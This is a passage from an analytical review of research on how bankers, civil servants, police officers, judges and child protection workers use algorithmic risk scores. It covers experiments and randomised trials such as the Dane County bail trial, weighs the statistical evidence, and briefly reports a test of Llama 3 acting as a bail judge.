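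*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) comes closer to separating the two steps in a working court. Kentucky judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when a new policy in June 2011 began recommending against money bail for those at low or moderate risk. The way of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off, and suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes if they had followed it.

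## Experiments with bankers, civil servants and judges

Professionals might use a risk score better than lay people because they have handled many real cases, or worse because they are less willing to take advice. Experiments so far have found little evidence that professionals use it better, but most of them leave out the private information that a professional could add.

One of the largest such experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions, some of them with an AI system's advice. European law requires people to oversee AI systems in both fields, and the researchers wanted to know whether this oversight prevents discrimination.

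### Lending in a game

The researchers needed applicants whose behaviour they could check, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. Each received a loan of 100 units of game money, worth €4.30, which a project turned into 300 units. Applicants could then send back any amount from nothing to 300 units, as a stand-in for repaying a loan, and on average they sent back 108. They also spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for performance at work.

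The researchers used these results to train two algorithms for lending and two for hiring. In each field, the "fair" algorithm used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" algorithm also used gender and nationality. Both generic algorithms gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

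The professionals, 705 from banking and 706 from personnel departments, each saw 12 pairs of applicants, with six facts about each applicant, and picked one from each pair. Of these, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw grades from the fair algorithm and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The algorithms graded each fact and the applicant overall. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic algorithm might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not. Participants earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had behaved, so bankers had a reason to look for people who had sent back a lot.

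The advice had little effect on individual choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when one overall grade was a plus and the other a minus. Choosing at random would give 50%. Participants followed the fair algorithm no more often than the generic one.

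Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those who saw advice earned no more than those who did not. This comparison probably overstates how well the algorithms perform. The applicants in the pairs came from the same 528 people whose results had trained the algorithms, and the researchers kept no separate test set. The algorithms may therefore have partly learned the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

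The algorithms' reported accuracy is high given how little information they had. In lending, the generic algorithm was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. The researchers counted the top 30% of applicants as a "yes", so answering "no" for everyone would have been right 70% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how well the algorithms would work on new people, and explain that they cared more about how professionals respond to advice than about how good the advice was. But the quality of the advice matters a great deal in judging whether the professionals were wrong to ignore it.

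### How weak advice tilted the choices

Without AI, the professionals' choices favoured women and Germans. With the generic algorithm, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair algorithm, the gender gap disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink.

Advice that participants mostly ignored could still reverse a bias because it nearly always pushed in the same direction. Suppose that participants without AI pick the man in 48 out of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If the algorithm favours the man every time and this wins him 5 more choices, participants now pick him in 53. Women as a group would go from slightly ahead to slightly behind, though few bankers would notice so small a change in their own decisions.

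Before they began, the professionals said how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Overall, 60% preferred Germans and 51% preferred men, although their unaided choices favoured women. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups. The researchers had worried that even a fair algorithm might help biased people discriminate more precisely, by giving them a neutral starting point to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

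Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic algorithm more often when its preferences matched their own. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow an algorithm mainly when it agrees with what they already believe about a group. But a person can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it. Suppose that, without AI, one banker picks the man in 55 pairs out of 100 and another picks him in 45. If an algorithm that always favours the man leads each banker to pick him 5 more times, the totals become 60 and 50. The first banker follows the algorithm more often, although it influenced both equally. Personal preferences had the same effect with and without AI, which fits the simpler explanation that the algorithm influenced participants equally, whatever their preferences.

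The researchers call the overall result algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the Commission's own summary, said more bluntly that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so we cannot tell from the results whether the professionals distrusted a machine in particular. They may have preferred their own reading of six facts to anyone else's.

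Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI system, and doubted that it could rate "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. The experiment gave them no chance to show that they could judge individual cases better, because it described each applicant with only six facts and left out individual circumstances.

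### Experiments with loan officers

Loan officers have biases even without an algorithm. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women*, showed 720 Egyptian loan officers past applications for small business loans and randomly changed the applicants' names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. Most of the gap came from weak applications, such as those with low credit scores or for loans that later defaulted. Jung concludes that the officers were generous to men rather than harsh to women.

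These officers saw no AI advice, but the result suggests where biased overrides would appear. A good algorithm would warn against the weak applications on which the officers were lenient to men. If they overrode the warning for men and accepted it for women, the lender would lose money and treat women worse. That would be a disparate interaction by gender, similar to the one Green and Chen found by race.

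Overrides can also counter discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans with an AI system's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the system had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for predictions but avoided explanations, which Chan interprets as wilful ignorance. They avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

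Chan's finding may help explain why the professionals in Germany and Italy followed the discriminatory algorithm as often as the fair one. They too earned more by picking applicants who performed well, and those interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A warning that an algorithm discriminates may have little effect on people whose pay or job depends on the outcome it predicts. The comparison is loose, because Chan's participants were not necessarily professionals and the European professionals could not avoid seeing the grades for gender and nationality.

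*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) tests changes to the advice itself. In a first experiment, 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors decided on loan applications. Some saw only the application, some also saw the AI system's exact risk figure, and some saw a coarser signal that sorted applicants into broad groups. Approval decisions were most accurate with the coarse signal, as long as the cut-off between groups was the one the researchers' theory recommended. Hoong and Dreyfuss then registered a follow-up experiment that adapts the signal to each loan underwriter, using that person's earlier decisions.

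Hiding the exact score from a reviewer can improve decisions when the reviewer gives the score too little weight. Suppose a loan officer rejects anyone whose risk she puts at 50% or more, and always moves halfway from her own estimate to the system's. She puts an applicant's risk at 30% and the system shows 60%, so she settles on 45% and approves the loan. If the system instead shows only "high risk", and she knows that 80% of such applicants default, she settles on 55% and rejects it. If 60% was right, rejecting the loan is the better decision.

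The same signal would mislead her if she had based her 30% on good information that the system lacked. Coarse signals therefore suit cases where the officer has little to add. They also give whoever sets the cut-off more power over the decision.

When loan officers have information the algorithm lacks, it may be better to encourage them to question its recommendations. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This cannot be general advice, because extra overrides help only if enough of them correct errors. The professionals in the European experiment already doubted their algorithm and had no extra facts to help them find its mistakes.

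Bankers also did no harm in a field experiment on investment advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave customers advice either from an AI system alone or from an AI system and a banker who had the final say. The bankers did not override the system inefficiently. The result applies only partly to risk scores, because investment advice is not a judgment about whether a person will default.

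### Civil servants after a scandal

Unlike the experiments with lenders, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's included a group that got the same advice from a person. Their paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), reports three studies in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, which came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Other evidence about the teacher contradicted the prediction, so a participant who followed it anyway might be showing automation bias.

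| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 members of the public | Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert | No sign of automation bias |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | The same, and the teacher's ethnic background | No sign of automation bias, but selective adherence to both kinds of advice |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | The same as in study 2 | No sign of automation bias or selective adherence |

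In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. This bias was no stronger or weaker when the prediction came from an algorithm rather than a human expert, which counts against the hope that neutral-looking numbers will make officials more even-handed.

The researchers tested for automation bias by comparing people's responses to algorithmic advice with their responses to an expert's. This would have detected extra deference to machines, but not a tendency to follow both kinds of advice too readily. Sele and Chugunova's participants in Zurich likewise treated a statistical model and another person much alike.

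The civil servants seem to have done better than the public, since the teacher's background did not affect how they used the advice. The sample of 1,345 civil servants was larger than the second study's, so sample size probably does not explain the missing effect. Timing is a likelier explanation, because the third study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because a risk algorithm treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

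If so, the result is encouraging because officials can learn to avoid the pattern, but their alertness may fade. The third study changed both the type of participant and the timing, so it cannot show whether civil servants would have resisted the stereotype a year earlier. The scandal itself is evidence that many officials had not resisted it in their daily work.

### Police officers and their own hunches

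Officials may also judge advice against their professional experience. For *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent a survey to about 400 Dutch police officers who did or had done street-level work, and analysed the answers of 124. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

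The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which location their colleagues would expect. Robbers of cash machines, for example, nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers expected to go to the location near the motorway. The system recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without a short explanation. The officers then rated how much they trusted the advice, from 1 to 7, and chose a location.

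| Recommended location | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected one | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

The officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, and explanations made no significant difference. Trust in advice that went against their expectations still averaged about 4.9, well above the middle of the scale and only 0.4 points below trust in advice that matched them. These ratings support a milder claim than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

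The link between trust and action was also weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, so a gap of 0.4 points would move the share of officers who follow the advice from, say, 60% to about 62%. Among officers who got no explanation, those who received the expected advice also trusted technology in general more, by up to 0.6 points, which complicates the comparison. Selten and colleagues think this difference hardly affected their findings, and that the advice itself may have caused it.

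They had also asked some officers to choose without AI advice, but left them out of the analysis because their choices could not help test the hypotheses about trust. Those choices would have shown how many officers would have chosen the expected location anyway. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the advice persuaded an officer or happened to match a decision the officer had already made, as with the two bankers above.

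Selten and colleagues argue that officers who weigh advice against their experience can correct a faulty system, but they will miss errors that match their own biases and may not change their minds when the system is fair. How often they correct a faulty system depends on how good their hunches are. The experiment could not measure that, because its scenarios had no actual offender and so no right location.

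*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay people on the same predictive policing task, which few other experiments have done. Explanations that combined text and images made the retired officers trust the AI system more but did not improve their decisions. No form of explanation helped either group trust the system appropriately. Experience seems to have changed how persuasive participants found an explanation without helping them see when the advice was wrong.

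### Judges and a poorer defendant

Judges must consider both how likely a person is to offend again and how much blame the person deserves for the crime when they pass sentence. A risk score estimates only the first. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, tested how adding a risk score affects the balance between the two. They randomly gave 340 American judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison.

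The defendant had been convicted of a drug offence. In two of the four versions of the case, he was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version in each pair included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the resulting chances of jail or prison.

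| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The judges were more lenient to the poorer man when they had no risk information, and more lenient to the better-off man when they had it. The average incarceration rate for the two men stayed at about 53%, so a court that tracked only how many people it locked up would have seen no effect.

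Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by the two purposes of sentencing, punishing past crimes and preventing new ones. Poverty can make a defendant seem less blameworthy, because hardship helps to explain the crime, but also more likely to reoffend. They suggest that the risk information prompted judges to think about the future, so that the same poverty counted against the defendant. This resembles Green and Chen's claim that a score makes people give more weight to risk.

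They also suggest that judges may have taken identical risk information to mean a higher risk for the poorer man. In that case, the sentences would show a disparate interaction by social class, and the judges' priorities need not have changed. The sentences alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Training judges to read scores consistently would address a difference in how they interpret risk, but not a change in their priorities.

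About 85 judges read each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Each of the two shifts of about 15 points could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 30 points. The reversal is more certain, because the gap between the defendants moved by 30 points in total, and chance would rarely produce a change that large.

Few such experiments have studied judges since. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still find substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between judges and courts.

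### What a written case leaves out

Written cases let researchers change one fact and keep the rest the same. In a real court, poorer defendants also tend to differ from richer ones in their records, their lawyers and the charges they face, so nobody could learn from sentencing records alone that the same man would be treated differently if he were a technician. Jung's swapped names isolate one detail in the same way. Written cases are the best method available for showing that a detail affects professionals' decisions, and in which direction.

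Skeem and colleagues deliberately wrote a borderline case between probation and prison, where irrelevant details are most likely to affect the decision, and warn that their experiment may overestimate the size of the effect. They tested one drug offence and a defendant of moderate to high risk. A judge in court also has a fuller file and meets the people involved, so any single detail probably counts for less.

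It is even harder to learn from an invented case whether a decision was right. The man in the sentencing experiment is fictional, so nobody can observe whether he reoffends or say which of the judges' sentences would have protected the public better. The Joint Research Centre avoided this problem by using real applicants who had either sent money back or kept it. This meant settling for a loan of only €4.30 and describing each applicant with only six facts, all of which the generic algorithm already used.

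That design removes the main advantage a professional might have, private information, such as a loan officer's knowledge that a local employer is about to close. It also removes irrelevant details that might sway their judgment.

Professionals also face different incentives in experiments than at work. Nobody reviews a judge's sentence in a hypothetical case, so an experiment leaves out the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess think makes people follow recommendations. This could make professionals look more independent of an algorithm than they would be at work. They also know that researchers are watching, and may take more care than usual to avoid seeming prejudiced, especially soon after a public scandal. Volunteers may already be more careful than their colleagues. Of the roughly 400 police officers the Dutch researchers invited, 152 responded.

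Evidence from real decisions suggests that scores influence judges less than experiments with written cases indicate. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them.

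## Randomised trials in courts and child protection agencies

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the last digit of a case number determined whether the judge at a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe this as the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with judges deciding real cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Unlike the professionals in the experiments with written cases, the judge dealt with real defendants and knew things about them that the score left out.

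### The Dane County trial

The main choice at these hearings is between a signature bond and cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing. Cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money with the court before leaving jail, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put it up. The choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay their bail and some with signature bonds remain because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked the jail to hold them.

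The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combined the PSA's two scores and violence flag with local considerations and recommended either a signature bond or cash bail.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence sometimes told the judge how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

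Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 195 | 162 |
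| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Share of cases in which they differed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, which eliminated roughly one disagreement in five. Lay people in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues switched to a program's answer at about the same rate when it contradicted theirs.

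The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the tool's recommendation, but the recommendation changed which defendants got it. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52%, and among the others it fell from 15% to 11%. If the tool is good at picking out risky defendants, this change should reduce errors.

### Measuring errors that nobody sees

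The judge can make two kinds of error. In a missed case, the judge gives a signature bond and the defendant is then arrested again. In a case of needless bail, which is a false positive, the judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe needless bail, but the trial can still measure how much the score changes how often it happens.

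Suppose that chance puts 100 defendants in each group.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 50 | 54 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 25 | 21 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25 | 25 |

Missed cases can be counted directly, and they fall from 25 to 21 with the score. The change in needless bail can be worked out from the number of harmless people the judge released. Because the two groups were formed at random, they contain the same number of harmless people on average, H. Without the score, the judge released 50 of them, so H − 50 got needless bail. With the score, the judge released 54, so H − 54 did. Needless bail therefore falls by 4, whatever H is.

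Needless bail falls by 4, from 15 to 11 if H is 65 and from 20 to 16 if H is 70. The judge therefore makes 8 fewer errors per 100 cases with the score, but nobody can tell whether the total fell from 40 to 32 or from 45 to 37.

Randomising whether a judge sees the risk score works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw it, since a defendant who learns that a tool rated him dangerous might behave differently because of it. Showing the score in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in other cases, which is harder to guarantee.

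### Whether the score reduced errors

The same calculation works with real counts from the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues. Of the 943 defendants whose score the judge did not see, 211 got a signature bond and were arrested again, and 494 got one and were not. Of the 948 whose score the judge saw, the figures were 202 and 503. With the score, missed cases were 1.1 percentage points lower and needless bail was 0.7 points lower, so errors were a little under 2 points lower in all. Chance could easily move that difference by 7 points in either direction.

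Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant change in either kind of error. The same was true when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. They conclude that the recommendations do not improve the judge's decisions.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the trial could hardly have detected an improvement. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points. If the judge only ever moved towards the tool's recommendation, the tool changed about 5.6% of decisions, so errors could have fallen by at most 5.6 points. That is less than the 7-point margin of error in the simple calculation. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics probably narrows the margin somewhat, but not enough to detect a realistic gain, such as 2 points. The trial does rule out a large harm or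 benefit.

Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' behaviour. They saw hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. The share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the pattern only suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

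### The tool without the judge

The trial can give only a range for how often the tool alone would err. Of every 100 defendants whose score the judge did not see, the tool would have set bail for about 21 whom the judge released, and released about 9 for whom the judge set bail. The judge and the tool agree on the other 70, so they make the same errors there.

The outcomes of the 21 defendants are known. Suppose 14 had no new arrest and 7 had one. Following the tool would then add 14 cases of needless bail and avoid 7 releases that led to a new arrest. Nobody knows how the 9 defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so the calculation has to cover both extremes, that none of them would have been arrested and that all of them would.

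| Compared with the judge, the tool makes | If all 9 were harmless | If all 9 would have had a new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless bail | 5 more | 14 more |
| Missed cases | 7 fewer | 2 more |
| All errors | 2 fewer | 16 more |

The tool sets more needless bail in either case, but it might make slightly fewer errors in total. The researchers' range is as narrow as the data allow because they also use the other group, in which the judge released more of the people the tool recommended releasing, so more outcomes are known.

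The real results follow the same pattern. When the outcome to avoid is a new arrest, the tool alone would have set needless bail substantially more often than the judge, with no significant difference in missed cases. The tool's total error rate was also significantly higher than the unaided judge's for non-white defendants, but the comparison was inconclusive for white defendants and for women.

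Whether the judge or the tool does better overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed case. In the example, suppose needless bail counts w times as much as a missed case. If the 9 would have behaved in the way most favourable to the tool, the tool adds 5 cases of needless bail and avoids 7 missed cases. So if 5w is more than 7, meaning w is more than 1.4, the judge does better however the 9 would have behaved.

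In the actual data, Ben-Michael and colleagues put this threshold at 1.78 for new arrests. In an earlier version of the analysis, they found thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is low because only about 5% of defendants had a new arrest for violence, so nearly all bail is needless by that measure. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

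Someone who thinks setting bail for a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing someone who then has a new arrest should therefore prefer the judge to the tool. For someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, the data on new arrests don't show which is better, so the paper's summary that replacing the judge with the tool "yields worse classification performance" is too strong.

The researchers also looked for when the tool might help. They found that a court should show the judge the recommendation only when the violence flag is on and the other two scores are fairly high, which would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

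### A language model as the judge

The same method can test any algorithm that can make a recommendation in each case, including one that the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a large language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose release or cash bail and then explain its choice. It recommended substantially more needless bail than the judge set, in every group of defendants, and did not miss significantly fewer cases.

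Llama 3 is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, and the test was hard even for its time. The model had no past cases from which to learn how often defendants get into trouble and none of the police officer's account, and it had to answer before explaining its reasoning. The result shows that a language model can be harsher than a judge when it has only a criminal record, but it is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full file.

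### One judge in one county

The published comparison uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. The trial has long finished, and Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised the final report for the county in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. With all the cases, the 7-point margin of error would shrink to between 4 and 5 points, which is still too wide to detect a small gain.

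Only one judge took part, according to Raji and Liu (2025) in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The finding that the judge did better than the tool could therefore reflect this judge's skill or leniency, and adding more cases would not make up for the lack of judges.

A trial of the same tool in four Utah counties shows how much that matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests there. The Utah judges held no hearing and decided online soon after the arrest, using the charges, the officer's account, any criminal record they looked up and, for a random half of the defendants, the PSA. The table compares their decisions with those in Dane County. "Release" means release without cash bail.

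| | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judge chose release, recommendation not shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judge chose release, recommendation shown | 74% | 24% |
| Judge agreed with the tool, not shown | 70% | 42% |
| Judge agreed with the tool, shown | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah, but the Utah judges imposed cash bail much more often than the Dane County judge. Following the tool automatically would have increased cash bail in Dane County and cut it by more than half in Utah. Someone who mainly wants to avoid needless bail might therefore prefer the judge's decisions in Dane County and the tool's recommendations in Utah.

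Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both places. Judges in Utah disagreed with the recommendation far more often when they couldn't see it, so the increase removed only about one in ten of their disagreements. They released more people when they saw it, which suggests that a score can make harsh judges slightly more lenient.

The Utah analysis also addresses a weakness in the Dane County method, which is based only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond. By that standard, cash bail is the right decision for anyone who would be arrested again on such a bond, even if bail does nothing to prevent the arrest. *Triage Score* distinguishes among people whom bail would keep from being arrested again, people who would be arrested again either way, and people who would be arrested again only because of bail, perhaps because they lost a job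 while in jail. To do this, the researchers have to assume they know everything that influenced the judge's decision. That is more believable in Utah than elsewhere, because they obtained the documents the judges worked from.

In the Utah analysis, neither the decisions made with the score nor those made without it were better under every weighting of the errors. The more heavily the researchers penalised cash bail itself, the more often the decisions made with the score were better. The score made the judges more lenient, so whether it improved their decisions depends largely on how much leniency is valued.

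### Child protection workers

Two trials in child protection agencies found clearer benefits. Workers at these agencies decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave workers access to an algorithm's risk score for these decisions. The trial included 4,681 children, and the two groups were similar in age, race, number of earlier reports and predicted risk.

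When workers had access to the score, hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower than when they decided without it. The gains were larger for disadvantaged groups. The agency also had less contact with Black children, and the fall in injuries makes it easier to see this as an improvement.

Hospital admissions are an unusually good outcome for a trial like this because a hospital admits an injured child whether or not the agency investigated the family. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups directly, without the reasoning about unseen outcomes that the bail trials needed. But such admissions are rare, so the size of the fall is uncertain. If 4% of the roughly 2,300 children in each group would normally be admitted, a 29% fall would mean about 27 fewer admissions, and chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about 12.

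The 29% is also the effect of having access to the score, not of using it, because workers did not always check it. *Better Together?* includes separate estimates of the effect of checking the score, based on workers' own records of when they did so, which probably understate how often they looked.

In early results from the trial, workers with the tool were less likely than workers without it to investigate families it rated as high risk, and more likely to investigate families it rated as low risk, so they did not improve by copying the algorithm. Grimon and Mills find that workers with the tool paid more attention to the complementary information it emphasised, and directed investigations to children in greater danger.

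Two invented reports show how both things could be true. One concerns a family with nine earlier reports and a complaint about a messy kitchen, and the other a family with no history and a baby with a bruised face. A score based largely on family history would rank the first family higher. A worker who can see that the score already includes the history may concentrate on the bruise instead. The lay people in Green and Chen's experiments instead counted a criminal record twice.

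This is the best evidence so far that a person and a score can complement each other, as should be possible when the reviewer has private information. The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, but it had no group of children for whom the algorithm decided alone. It therefore shows that assisted workers do better than unaided ones, as most of the lay experiments also found, but not whether they do better than the algorithm alone.

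In the second trial, workers seem to have followed the score more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention. A randomly chosen set of cases came with a risk score as well as the usual records. The score led to more services and more foster care placements for the children the algorithm rated most at risk, and little changed for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and racial gaps did not widen.

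Later reports are a weaker measure than injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family whom neighbours or teachers would have reported, so reports could fall because the agency removed more children. The data would look the same whether those children had been in danger at home and benefited from removal, or had been removed needlessly, the child protection equivalent of needless bail.

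### How a trial can change what it measures

A trial may also give a wrong estimate of a score's effect because of how it presents the score. Drug trials can usually assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another, but in a trial of a risk score the same judge decides cases with and without the score. Raji and Liu argue that the judge's experience with the first fifty cases affects how much weight the score gets in the fifty-first. They describe three ways this could happen, each of which depends on a choice the trial's researchers make.

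A trial that shows judges the score in only some cases may underestimate its effect. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may stick to a routine that doesn't need one. Suppose a judge disagrees with the tool in 30 cases out of 100. When the score appears in half of the cases, the judge gives way in one-fifth of the disagreements where it is shown. If it appeared in every case, the judge would give way in half of them. The trial would find that the score raises agreement by 6 points, but agreement would rise by 15 points once the county adopted it for every case.

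A trial's result can also depend on how often the tool recommends the harsher option. A judge can act on only so many warnings and may start to ignore them if there are too many. Researchers set this rate when they choose the cut-off for "high risk", so a trial with a low cut-off could make a good score look useless.

The last is how often the judge sees the tool make mistakes, since people lose trust in advice after seeing it be wrong. Judges see a skewed sample of these mistakes. The mistake is plain when a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who is then arrested again, but nobody finds out when a judge follows a recommendation to set bail for someone harmless. A judge who learns from visible mistakes will come to distrust the tool's recommendations to release more than its recommendations to set bail, even if the bail recommendations are wrong more often.

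The score can also affect cases where the judge doesn't see it. A judge who has read hundreds of PSA printouts may learn which facts the PSA counts and start to weigh them the same way in every case. The lay people in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment seem to have learned from earlier scores in this way. If judges do this, decisions in the two groups of cases would become more alike, and the trial would understate the score's effect.

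Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not affect judges' later decisions in Dane County, and point to a check in the earlier analysis that supports this. The check could probably detect an effect of one case on the next, but not a habit that built up over months. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate other designs, and showed how much the estimates could depend on the design. They didn't observe any judge working under a different design, so nobody knows the size or direction of the distortion.

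A better design would use many judges and vary the share of cases in which each sees the score. Researchers could then measure how much more often, if at all, judges follow the score if they always see it than if they see it half the time, which is impossible with one judge.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that avoids part of the problem by showing a score in every case. It covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2021–22. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10, and the two gave different ratings to more than 70% of them. For each application, the admissions officer saw one model's rating, chosen at random. A higher rating did not meaningfully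 raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two ratings were far apart. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and they used the ratings mainly to decide which files to read early or more carefully. Admission therefore did not depend on an arbitrary choice between two models, which is some protection against a faulty score. But officers who are influenced so little by scores would also gain little from a good one, and since everyone saw a rating, the experiment can't show whether having one helped.

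## What records of real overrides show

The Dane County trial involved one judge, so it could not show whether some judges use a score better than others. Ordinary court records can show this because they cover dozens of judges and thousands of overrides, often in courts that have used a score for years. But no researcher has randomly chosen half of those cases to come with a score. The best substitute so far is the rota that assigns cases to judges, which divides defendants among them almost as evenly as a lottery would.

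### A benchmark from New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York City bail judges with an algorithm that the researchers built afterwards from the court's records. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to see how people behave when free if a strict judge would have jailed them. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about what would have happened on release.

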